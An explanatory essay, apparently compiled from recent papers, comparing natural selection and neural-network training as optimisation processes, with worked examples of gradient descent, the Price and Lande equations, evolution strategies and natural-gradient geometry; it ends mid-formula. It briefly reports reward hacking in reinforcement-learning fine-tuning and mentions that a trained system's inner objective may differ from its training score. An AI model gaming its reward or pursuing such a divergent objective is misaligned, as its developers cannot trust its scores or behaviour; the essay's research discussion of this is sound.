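# Evolution and Machine Learning as Optimisation: How to Work Out What a Selection or Training Process Actually Reaches

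## What it means to call evolution or training an optimiser

In mathematics, optimisation is the search for values of some variables that make a chosen quantity as large or as small as possible. Biologists often describe natural selection as a process that maximises fitness, and computer scientists describe training a neural network as a process that minimises a number called the loss. Some recent work treats the two as one kind of process. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) presents natural selection, science and machine learning as successive learning algorithms that share the same mathematics. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) holds that selection "implicitly and automatically" computes the slope of fitness, the kind of quantity a training program computes explicitly.

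Population geneticists have long been less sure than evolutionary ecologists that natural selection maximises fitness. Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, quotes evolutionary ecology textbooks that assume it does, and contrasts them with the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, who called a naive version of the idea "misleading in general". The disagreement is partly about biology, but it also arises because "optimises" has several meanings, and a process can optimise in one sense but not in another.

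Training also differs from evolution in a basic way, because someone writes down the loss before training starts and the training program then calculates it repeatedly. Nobody writes down fitness, which is a summary of how organisms' success or failure at reproducing depends on their type.

### Genes, fitness and chance

A locus is a place in an organism's DNA, and an allele is one of the alternative sequences that can occupy it. The genotype is the list of alleles that an organism carries, at one locus or at all of them. The phenotype is its observable traits, such as height, colour or resistance to a disease. Genotype influences phenotype but does not fully determine it. *Population genetics* (Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen, 2024) gives the example of flamingos, which get their pink from pigments in their food and do not inherit it. Humans carry two copies of most genes, one from each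 parent. A person is a homozygote at a locus if the two alleles there are identical, and a heterozygote if they differ.

New alleles arise through mutation, a change in the DNA sequence. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in phenotype, offspring inherit some of the difference, and some phenotypes leave more offspring on average. In an example from Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues, birds prefer to eat red beetles, so dark beetles leave more offspring. The offspring resemble their parents, so the population darkens over generations, without anything comparing the beetles with a standard of what a good beetle would be.

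The fitness of a type is the expected number of offspring, or copies, that each member leaves. Mean fitness is the average across the population, and a type's relative fitness is its fitness divided by mean fitness. In an asexual population, a type's expected share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its relative fitness. Suppose a type makes up half of the population and has fitness 1.1, while everyone else has fitness 1.0. Mean fitness is then 1.05, and the type's expected share rises from 50 per cent to 0.5 × 1.1 / 1.05, or 52.4 per cent.

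The word "expected" matters because populations are finite, so frequencies also change at random. This random change is called genetic drift, and it often outweighs selection. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, go through a classic calculation by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. A new mutation raises its carrier's expected number of offspring from 1 to 1 + s, where s is small and the actual number varies at random around the expectation. The mutation avoids early extinction with a probability of about 2s. With an advantage of 1 per cent, about 98 of every 100 such beneficial mutations disappear.

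### Parameters, loss and reward

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a next word. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, which are called its parameters. The loss measures how badly the network does on its data. For numerical predictions, a common loss is the average squared difference between the prediction and the right answer. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, derives this loss from the maximum likelihood principle, which selects the parameters that make the observed data most probable. He adds that the principle is a choice many people find natural, not a theorem.

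Gradient descent is the basic method of training. The program works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the loss's response from a small random batch of the data at each step, which takes far less computation than using all the data. The estimate is noisy, so a step that lowers the loss on the batch may raise it on the data as a whole.

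In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number, the reward, rather than having its output compared with a right answer. Training changes the parameters to raise the expected total reward. Someone again chooses how the reward is calculated. The reward may be the score of a game or the output of a second model that developers have fitted to people's judgements.

### A written loss and a summarised fitness

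A training program calculates the loss and its slope, then uses the slope to change the parameters. Without the loss, there would be no update. Fitness has no such role in nature, and philosophers disagree about what it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most of them treat an individual's fitness as a propensity, or disposition, to leave a certain number of offspring, much as fragility is a disposition to break. An unlucky organism can have this disposition and still die without offspring. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew instead take the fitness of a trait to be "a measure of evolutionary change not a cause". An expected number of offspring can be interpreted either way, but under neither interpretation has anyone set that number as a target.

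Mathematical models can hide this difference, because a modeller does write fitness values down. Smith and colleagues distinguish the short-term fitness that a model assigns to each type from the long-run results, such as the chance of spreading through a population, that the modeller derives from it. An assigned fitness is a hypothesis about organisms. If it is wrong, the model predicts badly and the organisms carry on as before. A badly chosen loss produces a different network. (Plant breeding and evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that mutate and select candidate solutions, sit closer to training in this respect, since there a person does decide what counts as a good candidate.)

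It is also unclear which summary of offspring numbers should count as fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Robert Brandon's example of two types of organism, one that leaves two offspring every year and one that alternates between one and three. Both average two, but over any two years the first type multiplies fourfold and the second threefold, so the first takes over. *On geometric mean fitness* concludes that no measure of fitness is correct for all purposes, and that the right one depends on the question and the model. The claim that evolution maximises fitness has content only if somebody specifies the measure before looking at which types won. *Towards the Construction of a Mathematically Rigorous Framework* points out that defining the fittest types as whichever ones selection favours risks tautology.

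### Gradient, curvature and constraint in one example

An objective function is a rule that gives every candidate a single number, which an optimisation procedure then raises or lowers. Raising a quantity is the same task as lowering its negative, so nothing in the mathematics hangs on the fact that biologists speak of maxima and computer scientists of minima. Take a model with two parameters, x and y, and the loss

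L(x, y) = ½x² + 2y².

The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each variable. Here it is (x, 4y). Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the current position. Starting at (4, 2) with a learning rate of 0.2, the first three steps are these:

| Step | Position (x, y) | Gradient | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (4, 2) | (4, 8) | 16 |
| 1 | (3.2, 0.4) | (3.2, 1.6) | 5.44 |
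| 2 | (2.56, 0.08) | (2.56, 0.32) | 3.29 |
| 3 | (2.048, 0.016) | (2.048, 0.064) | 2.10 |

After three steps y is almost zero, while x still has about half of its starting value, because the loss has different curvature in the two directions. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, and it is 1 in the x direction and 4 in the y direction. Each step therefore multiplies x by 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 and y by 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, has these two curvatures on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

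A larger learning rate can make the loss rise. At 0.6 the factor for y becomes −1.4, so y overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands further up the other side. Starting from (4, 2), the loss rises from 16 to 16.96 on the first step and to about 30.9 on the second. Hanada proves that gradient descent lowers the loss if the learning rate is small enough. For this function the rate has to be below 0.5, which is 2 divided by the largest curvature.

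At (0, 0) the gradient is zero and the function curves upwards in every direction, so the point is a minimum. It is also the global minimum, the lowest point anywhere. A function with several valleys has several local minima, each lower than its surroundings, and gradient descent with small steps can settle in one that is far from the lowest. Hanada shows that squared loss has a single minimum when fitting a straight line to sufficiently varied data, but there is no such guarantee for neural networks.

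A zero gradient does not guarantee even a local minimum. If the function is ½x² − 2y² instead, the gradient at (0, 0) is still zero, but the point is a saddle point, where the loss rises along x and falls along y. Gradient descent converges to it if y starts at exactly zero, but not if y starts at 0.01, because each step at a learning rate of 0.2 multiplies y by 1.8, taking it to about 3.6 after ten steps.

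A constraint restricts which candidates are available. If the original loss is subject to the constraint x + y = 5, the best permitted point is (4, 1), where the loss is 10 and the gradient is (4, 4). This gradient is perpendicular to the permitted line, so no permitted move lowers the loss. Biologists who call organisms optimal nearly always mean that they are the best of what Birch calls the biologically feasible options. An animal at a constrained optimum may well look badly designed to someone who does not know the constraint.

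### Five questions in one word

To say that a process optimises some quantity may be to answer any of these questions:

1. Which way does the process move? The quantity might improve at every step, or only on average, or not reliably at all.
2. Where does it stop? The resting place might be a global optimum, a local one, or a point that is no optimum of any kind.
3. How long does it take? An optimum that exists may still be out of reach in the time available.
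4. Which of several equally good results does it favour?
5. What does the resulting organism or model itself pursue, if it pursues anything?

Birch argues that a tendency for selection to increase fitness does not imply that populations come to rest at fitness peaks, or the reverse. A population might climb whenever it moves and still come to rest partway up a slope. Every peak might also be a resting place even if selection is poor at driving populations towards one. He also distinguishes the mean fitness of a population from the fitness of its individual members, since a conclusion about one does not establish a conclusion about the other.

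*The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus* followed 118 lineages, some of which passed through large bottlenecks (many individuals carried over at each transfer) and some through small ones. Mean fitness rose in both groups, with shrinking gains, but the groups ended at different levels. Final fitness averaged 1.48 times the ancestor's in the large-bottleneck lineages and 1.38 times in the others. The evidence for the rise is firmer than the evidence for the difference in endpoints, which is small beside the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.22) and has a p-value of 0.038.

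Sickle-cell anaemia, Birch's own example, separates the questions more sharply. Two copies of the sickle-cell allele cause the disease, whereas one copy protects against malaria. Suppose fitness is 0.9 for people with no copy, 1 for those with one and 0.2 for those with two, figures chosen for easy arithmetic rather than measured. Suppose also that half of all alleles at the locus are the sickle-cell allele and that people mate at random. Half of all newborns then have one copy, and mean fitness is 0.775. One generation of selection lowers the allele's frequency from 0.5 to 0.387 and raises mean fitness to 0.843. The frequency stops changing when it reaches one ninth. Mean fitness is then 0.911, and any shift in frequency would reduce it.

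So mean fitness has risen to its maximum, while the share of newborns with the fittest genotype, the heterozygous one, has dropped from 50 per cent to about 20. Selection cannot fill the population with heterozygotes, because on average only half of the children of two heterozygous parents are heterozygous. Whether this counts as optimisation depends on whether we are judging the population as a whole or the people in it.

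The remaining questions have separate answers in the same model. The allele takes about 45 generations to rise from a frequency of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and a single new copy has roughly a four in five chance of dying out early. If a second mutation had exactly the same effects, the fitness values would not determine which of the two became common, and the outcome could depend on which happened to arise first. The carriers need not be pursuing reproduction, since one copy of the allele protects a person against malaria whether or not that person wants children.

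Training can be divided in the same way. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a + b, the correct multiplier is 2, and the loss is ½(a + b − 2)². Every pair of parameters that adds up to 2 has zero loss. The slope is the same in a as in b, so gradient descent always changes both by the same amount. It goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and from (3, 0) to (2.5, −0.5). Only the starting point determines which of these equally good results it reaches. A low loss also does not show what a model responds to. Hanada imagines a set of photographs in which several huskies stand in snow, so a classifier could learn the misleading rule that snow means dog. A system that chooses actions may also have an inner objective, a quantity that the system itself represents and acts on, which may differ from the one used to score it in training.

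The following sections take these questions in order, for both evolution and training. The first section covers the direction of change. Finding it requires an exact rule of change, a way of measuring distance, and a test of whether any quantity rises at all. Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem has caused much of the confusion about whether one does. The stopping point comes next and depends on the shape of the fitness or loss landscape, a picture that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. The remaining sections cover the time required, the choice among equally good solutions, and the objectives of the resulting organisms and models.

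## Writing down the rule of change

A rule of change takes the state of a population or a model at one moment and gives its state at the next. For selection, the usual starting point is the equation George Price published in 1970. It divides the change in a trait's average value into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and offspring.

### The Price equation

Suppose that type i has trait value zᵢ, makes up a share qᵢ of the population and has relative fitness wᵢ. The mean trait is z̄ = Σ qᵢzᵢ. After reproduction, the descendants of type i make up a share qᵢwᵢ. They may also differ from their parents, so let Δzᵢ be the average difference. The mean among the offspring is then

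z̄′ = Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ),

and subtracting the old mean gives

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ.

Relative fitness averages 1, so the first sum is the covariance of fitness and trait, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The other sum is the average of Δz, with each parent weighted by its fitness. This is the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The covariance is the selection part. It is positive if individuals with high trait values leave more offspring, whatever the reason. The expectation is the transmission part, which covers mutation, a changed environment and anything else that makes offspring differ from their parents on average.

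Take three types with trait values 1, 2 and 3:

| Trait value | Share before | Relative fitness | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.30 |

If offspring exactly resemble their parents, the mean rises from 2 to 2.1. The variance of the trait is 0.5, and fitness rises by 0.2 for each unit of the trait. Multiplying the variance by this slope gives 0.1, the same as the change in the mean. The two are always equal because the slope of the least-squares line through the fitness values is by definition the covariance divided by the variance.

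Suppose that every offspring falls 0.05 short of its parent. The transmission part is then −0.05, which cancels half of the gain from selection, so the mean rises only to 2.05. The weighting by fitness matters if the shortfall is uneven. If only the offspring of the type with value 3 fall short, by 0.1, the transmission part is −0.03 rather than −0.025, because those parents are 25 per cent of the population but produce 30 per cent of the offspring.

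### Lande's equation

Organisms have many traits and inherit them imperfectly. Russell Lande's equation, from papers of 1976 and 1979, deals with both facts:

Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here z̄ is the list of mean trait values. The selection gradient β lists the slope of relative fitness with respect to each trait, holding the other traits constant. G is the additive genetic covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries measure the variation in each trait that parents reliably pass on, and its other entries measure how much inherited variation in one trait is associated with inherited variation in another.

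Suppose two traits have heritable variances of 0.5 and 0.3 and a covariance of −0.2, and only the first trait affects fitness, with a slope of 0.2. The first trait changes by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the second changes by −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04, although it has no effect on fitness. Peter and Rosemary Grant estimated such slopes for Galápagos finches in the drought of 1977 and obtained 0.23 for weight, 0.43 for bill depth and −0.17 for bill length. The negative slope means that, among birds of the same weight and bill depth, those with shorter bills did better. The average bill need not have become shorter, because selection for weight and depth could have increased length.

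Imperfect inheritance can give the same figures as the population in the worked example where every offspring fell short by 0.05. Suppose offspring are on average half as far from the population mean as their parents. Parents with value 1 then have offspring averaging 1.5, and parents with value 3 have offspring averaging 2.5. The heritable variance is half of 0.5, or 0.25, so Lande's equation gives a rise of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The Price equation gives the same rise, with a selection part of 0.1 and a transmission part of −0.05.

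If selection stopped, the population with a constant shortfall would see its mean fall by 0.05 in the next generation, while the one whose offspring are only closer to the average would keep the same mean. The Price equation is correct for both populations, and applying it to one generation's figures cannot show which is which. Lande's equation assumes a particular model of inheritance, so an experiment could show it to be wrong.

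### Frank's law

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation and arrives at a single form for selection and for most training methods:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here θ is a list of mean traits or model parameters. The force f is the slope of performance, which is fitness in biology and negative loss in training. The metric M is a matrix that rescales the force, so the same slope can produce a large move in one direction and a small one in another. The bias b is systematic change that does not come from the current force, and the noise ξ is random change that averages to zero.

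Frank derives the rule from the Price equation in a few steps. With several traits, the selection part of the equation equals Mf, where M is the covariance matrix of the traits and f is the slopes of fitness. The transmission part becomes b, and Frank then adds ξ. To get from a population to a single model, he lets the population shrink around its mean. The fitted slopes then become ordinary gradients, and the designer of the training method chooses M, which no longer has to be a covariance matrix.

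The table below fills in the terms. Newton's method is a classical procedure that uses both the slope and the curvature of the loss. Adam, a very common method for training neural networks, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. It uses the first average as momentum, so that earlier gradients influence the current step, and the second to take smaller steps for parameters whose gradients have been large.

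| Process | Metric M | Force f | Bias b | Noise ξ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural selection | Covariance matrix of the traits | Slopes of relative fitness | Average difference between offspring and parents, weighted by fitness | Genetic drift |
| Gradient descent | The learning rate, equal in all directions | Negative gradient of the loss | None | None |
| SGD | The learning rate, equal in all directions | Negative gradient on all the data | None | Error from using a small batch, times the learning rate |
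| Newton's method | Inverse of the Hessian | Negative gradient of the loss | None | None |
| Adam | Learning rate divided by the root of the average squared gradient, separately for each parameter | Negative gradient of the loss | Momentum from past gradients, rescaled by M | Batch error, rescaled by M |

(For Adam, Frank leaves out a correction that the standard version applies to its running averages, which matters mostly in the first steps.)

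The loss ½x² + 2y² from the previous section shows what the metric does. At (4, 2) the force is (−4, −8). With a learning rate of 0.2, gradient descent moves by (−0.8, −1.6). Newton's method divides each component by its curvature, 1 for x and 4 for y, so it moves by (−4, −2) and reaches the minimum in one step. Standard Adam's first step, with the same learning rate, is about (−0.2, −0.2), because it divides each component by its own size. If log fitness is instead the negative of the loss, a population with a small heritable variance of 0.05 in x and none in y moves by about (−0.2, 0). It cannot respond in y, although the slope is steeper in that direction.

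Frank describes both Newton's matrix and the covariance matrix as inverse curvature. Newton's matrix comes from the curvature of the loss, whereas the covariance matrix describes the spread of the population, and Frank's point is that a narrower distribution is more sharply curved. A population doesn't necessarily vary most in the directions where the fitness surface is flattest, but selection near a peak pushes it that way by removing variation fastest in the sharply curved directions. If x and y both start with variance 0.1 and there is no mutation, ten generations of selection in an asexual population with normally distributed traits reduce the variance to 0.05 in x and 0.02 in y. The ratio of the variances is then 2.5 and approaching the 4 that Newton's method would use, but the population's steps shrink along with the variances.

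### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are training methods that estimate the gradient by scoring random changes to a model. Each round starts with parameters θ and makes N altered copies, θ + σεₙ, where εₙ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and σ sets the size of the changes. The program scores every copy and then moves the original parameters towards the copies that did well:

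θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ.

Zₙ is the score of copy n after subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation, and α is the learning rate. The process discards the copies after each round.

An example with one parameter shows why this recovers a slope. If the score is −½θ², the slope at θ = 4 is −4. Changes of +0.1 and −0.1 give scores of −8.405 and −7.605. Multiplying each raw score by its ε (+1 or −1), averaging, and dividing by σ (0.1) gives −4. Standardising the scores turns them into −1 and +1, which preserves the direction of the slope but loses its size.

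This needs no backpropagation, the procedure that calculates exact gradients by working backwards through a network, so it works when no usable gradient exists. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to train a model on a score for how its answer to a question relates to its separate answer to a question about its own knowledge. The model processes the two questions as independent inputs, so backpropagation cannot carry a gradient from one to the other.

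In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the parameters of seven language models with only 30 copies per round, although most researchers had assumed that random search would be hopeless with billions of parameters. The task, Countdown, was to combine given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. Evolution strategies beat two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on every model. They raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with three billion parameters from 10.0 per cent to 60.5, against 32.5 for the best reinforcement learning result. The smallest margin was on a Llama model with one billion parameters, where evolution strategies reached 16.8 per cent and the best reinforcement learning result was 14.5.

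Qiu and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each reinforcement learning experiment but used one fixed set for evolution strategies, so the gap is unlikely to come from extra tuning of their own method. However, the test is one narrow puzzle, and the methods may rank differently on other tasks. They also report that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, meaning high scores obtained by undesirable behaviour. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) extends the comparison to mathematical reasoning and uses a different measure, pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right.

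It is surprising that 30 copies are enough. If the score is nearly linear over the range of the changes, the useful part of the update has length α, while the random error has length of about α√(d/N) for d parameters and N copies. With half a billion parameters and 30 copies, the error is about 4,000 times as long as the useful part. The method could still work if changes in most directions barely affect the score, which is plausible for a model that has already had extensive training. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data, requires large populations. A small population may therefore be enough to adjust a capable model but far too small to train one from scratch.

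Evolution strategies fit Frank's formula easily. They estimate the slope from a population and use the same metric in every direction. But they resemble natural selection less than their name suggests, because the basic method averages all its candidates into one model and has no surviving lineages. The variant CMA-ES also reshapes its random changes to search more widely in directions where the surface is less curved. Frank contrasts this with biology, where strong selection uses up variation that mutation may take a long time to restore.

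### From mutation to gradient descent

Two earlier results connect mutation and gradient descent more directly by deriving the update from a mutation procedure. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) mutate a single network by adding a random number with variance σ² to each parameter at each step. They keep the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔU, they keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is.

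With one parameter and a positive slope g, the procedure accepts every small downward change. It rejects an upward change of size ε with a probability of about βgε. These rejections leave an average movement of −(βσ²/2)g per step. That is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise with variance σ². (*Direct From Darwin* quotes the rate without the factor of a half.)

Noise can hide the effect of the slope for many steps. With β = 1, σ = 0.01 and a slope of 4, the average movement is 0.0002 per step, while a typical random movement is 0.01. The total average movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the typical total random movement grows with the square root of that number, so they become equal after 2,500 steps if the slope stays the same. When β is infinite, so that the procedure accepts no increase in the loss, the average step still points down the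 gradient, but its length no longer depends on the steepness.

The result is exact only in the limit of very small mutations. A single network mutates, and a formula from statistical physics determines whether each mutation is kept. The result proves that a process can follow a gradient without calculating one, but it doesn't establish that natural populations do so, because the model includes no population, reproduction or competition.

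*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts instead from a population-genetics model by John Gillespie and H. Allen Orr, in which each beneficial mutation spreads through the population before the next one arises. The paper's algorithm tries N random changes, scores each separately and keeps the best. The paper proves that, if the surface is smooth and the gradient is not zero, the algorithm's step approaches the SGD step on average as N goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero.

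Real populations are far from this limit. Kucharavy and colleagues calculate that with more than about 100 parameters, random sampling has no realistic chance of coming within 30 degrees of the gradient. Yet when they trained a network of 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using 20 candidates per step, it passed 60 per cent accuracy after 800 steps. This is far better than guessing, though well below what ordinary gradient training achieves on the same images. They suggest that it worked because a network with many spare parameters has many acceptable directions. SGD's steps also vary widely in direction. With batches of four images, two steps from the same position most often differed by about 80 degrees.

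They also argue that averaging several good changes, as evolution strategies do, is probably a mistake, because the changes that lowered the loss were nearly at right angles to one another, as random changes are. This is weak evidence, since almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles when there are thousands of parameters. If each good change contains a small component along the gradient, averaging keeps that component while the unrelated parts partly cancel. The Countdown results show that averaging can work well, at least in fine-tuning.

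### Grimmer's test of the unification

Daniel Grimmer, in *Direct From Darwin*, accepts Frank's formula but calls it "taxonomic rather than generative". We can use it to sort the parts of an existing algorithm into four categories, but not to work out which kinds of reproduction, mutation and death would produce that algorithm, or whether any would. He objects most to the noise, which Frank adds to complete the formula without deriving it from genetic drift. Frank would concede part of this, since he describes the formula as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis.

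Grimmer's alternative assumes an asexual population with continuous traits, fitness that does not depend on how common each type is, and mutations that average zero and have variance μ² in every direction. He follows a small, normally distributed group within this population. In each generation, the group's mean moves by its variance V times the slope of log fitness, and mutation adds μ² to the variance. V therefore acts as a learning rate, or as a metric if it differs between directions.

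The variance would keep growing, so Grimmer divides the group into narrower groups and follows one of them at random. This is where the noise comes from. If a crowd with a wide spread of heights splits into groups that each have a narrow spread, the group averages must differ, and picking one group at random shifts the average. The variance lost within groups equals the variance gained between their averages. The random shift must therefore have variance

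W = μ²I − (V_next − V),

where I is the identity matrix, which applies the mutation variance equally in all directions. Suppose that μ² is 0.0001 and the modeller lowers the learning rate from 0.010 to 0.009. The noise must have variance 0.0011, or eleven times as much as with a constant rate. Raising the learning rate by more than 0.0001 in one generation would need a negative variance, so it is impossible. Whitelam and colleagues' noise matches this only when the learning rate is constant. Their scheme could produce a falling rate only if the strictness of the test or the mutation rate changed on a schedule, and Grimmer sees no biological reason for either.

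With this noise added, SGD and many approximations to Newton's method count as simulations of asexual evolution if the group stays small relative to the curvature of the surface and its variance does not depend on the slope at its new position. Adam does not qualify because its momentum can keep moving the parameters when the current gradient is zero, whereas a population with no fitness slope moves only by drift.

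Grimmer's remedy stretches the group's variance along the direction of past movement. Momentum then amplifies the response to a current slope and has no effect without one. The altered method gives Adam's usual momentum when the current gradient equals the running average of past gradients, and no momentum when the two are at right angles in the method's own metric. Grimmer also makes the rescaling depend only on earlier gradients. Both versions of Adam succeeded on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a narrow curved ridge, while plain noisy gradient ascent wandered. The test has only two parameters, however. The factor that multiplies the momentum averaged 0.91 but had a standard deviation of 28, so the altered method can differ greatly from Adam at individual steps.

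The verdict on Adam also depends on the assumption that mutation is unbiased. In the worked example, a shortfall of 0.05 in every offspring moves the mean even without selection. A population with a persistent bias in transmission can therefore move on a flat fitness landscape, and Frank's b allows for this. Grimmer is right that selection acting on blind mutations has no momentum. Defending unaltered Adam as a model of evolution would require identifying a mechanism that makes offspring differ from their parents in the direction the lineage has been moving.

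### Choosing a description that can fail

The Price equation holds for any population, even one that changes at random, if the researcher calculates each type's fitness, w, by dividing its new share by its old one. Frank separates this descriptive use, which makes no prediction, from the deductive one, in which the researcher specifies fitness first and uses it to predict the new shares.

Even then, one generation's covariance does not determine the next generation's. In the worked example without the transmission bias, the variance falls from 0.5 to 0.49 after one generation and mean fitness rises by 2 per cent. If each type keeps the same expected number of offspring, the next increase in the mean is about 0.096, not 0.1. Projecting the original 0.1 forward assumes that the variance and slope stay constant, and using Lande's equation over many generations requires a similar assumption about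 G.

A description may also track too few quantities. If the three types had relative fitnesses of 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9, the covariance with the trait would be zero and the mean would stay at 2, but selection would still reduce the variance from 0.5 to 0.45. A rule for the mean alone would miss this change. The same problem arises with Adam. Two runs with identical parameters and gradients can take different steps because their running averages differ, so the state must include both averages for a rule to predict Adam's path.

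## Choosing how distance is measured

Gradient descent moves in the direction in which the loss falls fastest for a given distance, so the direction depends on how we measure distance. The usual rule adds up the squared changes in all the variables. If one variable is a bird's mass in kilograms and another is its wing length in millimetres, a change of one kilogram counts the same as a change of one millimetre. Switching from kilograms to grams changes which direction is steepest.

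A metric settles the matter by giving every small step a cost. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Riemannian game dynamics*, choose the step z that maximises

f · z − ½ zᵀgz.

Here f lists the slopes of performance, so f · z is the improvement that the step would bring if the slopes stayed the same. The matrix g is the metric, and zᵀgz is the squared length of the step. Without the cost there would be no best step, because doubling any improving step would double the predicted improvement. At the maximum f − gz = 0, so

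z = g⁻¹f.

The matrix M in Frank's law is this inverse, g⁻¹. Frank calls M itself the metric, but in this section the metric is g, so a large entry in M means that movement adds little distance. On the loss ½x² + 2y², Newton's method weights squared movement in y four times as heavily as squared movement in x, which is why it goes straight to the minimum.

Any direction that improves performance is the steepest direction under some metric, so we learn very little from the claim that a process takes the steepest path unless there is an independent reason for choosing the metric.

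### Selection as steepest ascent

Suppose that nᵢ is the number of organisms of type i, and that each type grows at the rate dnᵢ/dt = fᵢnᵢ. Fitness here is a growth rate, births minus deaths per member, because time is continuous. The frequency pᵢ is nᵢ divided by the total, so it rises with the type's own growth and falls with the growth of the whole population. The total grows at the average rate f̄ = Σ pⱼfⱼ, which gives the replicator equation:

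dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

The cost formula gives the same equation if the squared length of a step is Σ zᵢ²/pᵢ. This is the Shahshahani metric, under which a given change in frequency is a longer step for a rare type than for a common one. The changes must sum to zero because frequencies always sum to one. Maximising the improvement minus the cost under this constraint gives fᵢ − zᵢ/pᵢ = λ, where λ is the same for every type. So zᵢ = pᵢ(fᵢ − λ), and the changes sum to zero only if λ is mean fitness. If the fitnesses are constant, fᵢ is the slope of mean fitness with respect to pᵢ, and selection is gradient ascent on mean fitness.

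Take three types, A, B and C. Mean fitness is 1.014.

| Type | Frequency | Fitness | Rate of change under selection | Ordinary gradient, projected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 1.0 | −0.0126 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.09 | 1.1 | +0.00774 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.5 | +0.00486 | +0.3 |

The last column uses ordinary distance. Its entries must also sum to zero, so each is the type's fitness minus the unweighted average fitness of the three types, 1.2. Type B is fitter than the average organism but less fit than the average type, so its share rises under selection and falls under the ordinary gradient.

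Each direction is the steepest under its own measure of distance. A step along the ordinary gradient raises mean fitness 18 per cent less than a selection step of the same Shahshahani length, but 82 per cent more than one of the same ordinary length.

The paths differ as well. Under selection, B climbs from 9 per cent to about 13 per cent and starts to decline only when mean fitness passes 1.1, after 6.2 units of time. Under the ordinary gradient, B is gone after 0.9 units. Both populations end up entirely C.

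If C were absent at the start, even the endpoints would differ. The replicator equation multiplies every change by the type's current frequency, so a missing type stays missing, whereas the ordinary gradient would introduce C. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe this difference for games in general. The replicator equation stops whenever all the types present do equally well, but the dynamics based on ordinary distance stop only if, in addition, no absent type would do better.

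Motoo Kimura showed in 1958 that selection raises mean fitness at the maximum rate if the allowed changes in frequency are limited by a particular nonlinear formula. According to Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, Siavash Shahshahani and Ethan Akin gave this result a firm geometric basis in 1979. The same measure of distance also appears in statistics, where it has nothing to do with fitness, which suggests that the formula is not just an arbitrary choice that makes Kimura's theorem true.

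### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how strongly a change in a parameter affects the probabilities of different outcomes. It is the squared slope of each outcome's log probability, averaged over the outcomes. A step z in the frequencies changes log pᵢ by about zᵢ/pᵢ, so the average of the squares is Σ pᵢ(zᵢ/pᵢ)², or Σ zᵢ²/pᵢ, which is the Shahshahani formula.

Two populations are far apart by this measure if a small random sample is enough to distinguish them. When a type rises from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent of a population, the squared length of the change is about 25 times that of a rise from 50 per cent to 50.1 per cent. Detecting the rise from 50 per cent requires sampling about 25 times as many organisms.

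Baez (2021) proves in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that when distance is measured this way, the squared speed of a population under the replicator equation equals its variance in fitness. Both are 0.0032 in the example with types A, B and C. The result holds even if fitness depends on the numbers of each type, but mean fitness might not rise in that case.

### The natural gradient and mirror descent

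Shun-ichi Amari's natural gradient applies the same method to training. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, so the length of a step depends on how much it changes the model's probabilities rather than its parameters.

Suppose that a model gives an event a probability of 0.1, and the event occurs in half of the data. Performance is the average log probability of what happened. A program might store the probability p itself, or it might store the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The slope of performance is 4.44 with respect to the probability and 0.4 with respect to the log-odds. At a learning rate of 0.01, ordinary gradient ascent takes the probability from 0.1 to 0.144 in one program and to 0.1004 in the other. The Fisher information is 11.1 for the probability and 0.09 for the log-odds. If each program divides its slope by its Fisher information, both arrive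 at about 0.104. (The agreement is exact only for very small steps.)

Mirror descent starts from a convex function φ, one that curves upwards everywhere, and takes a step such that

∇φ(θ_new) = ∇φ(θ) + η∇U(θ),

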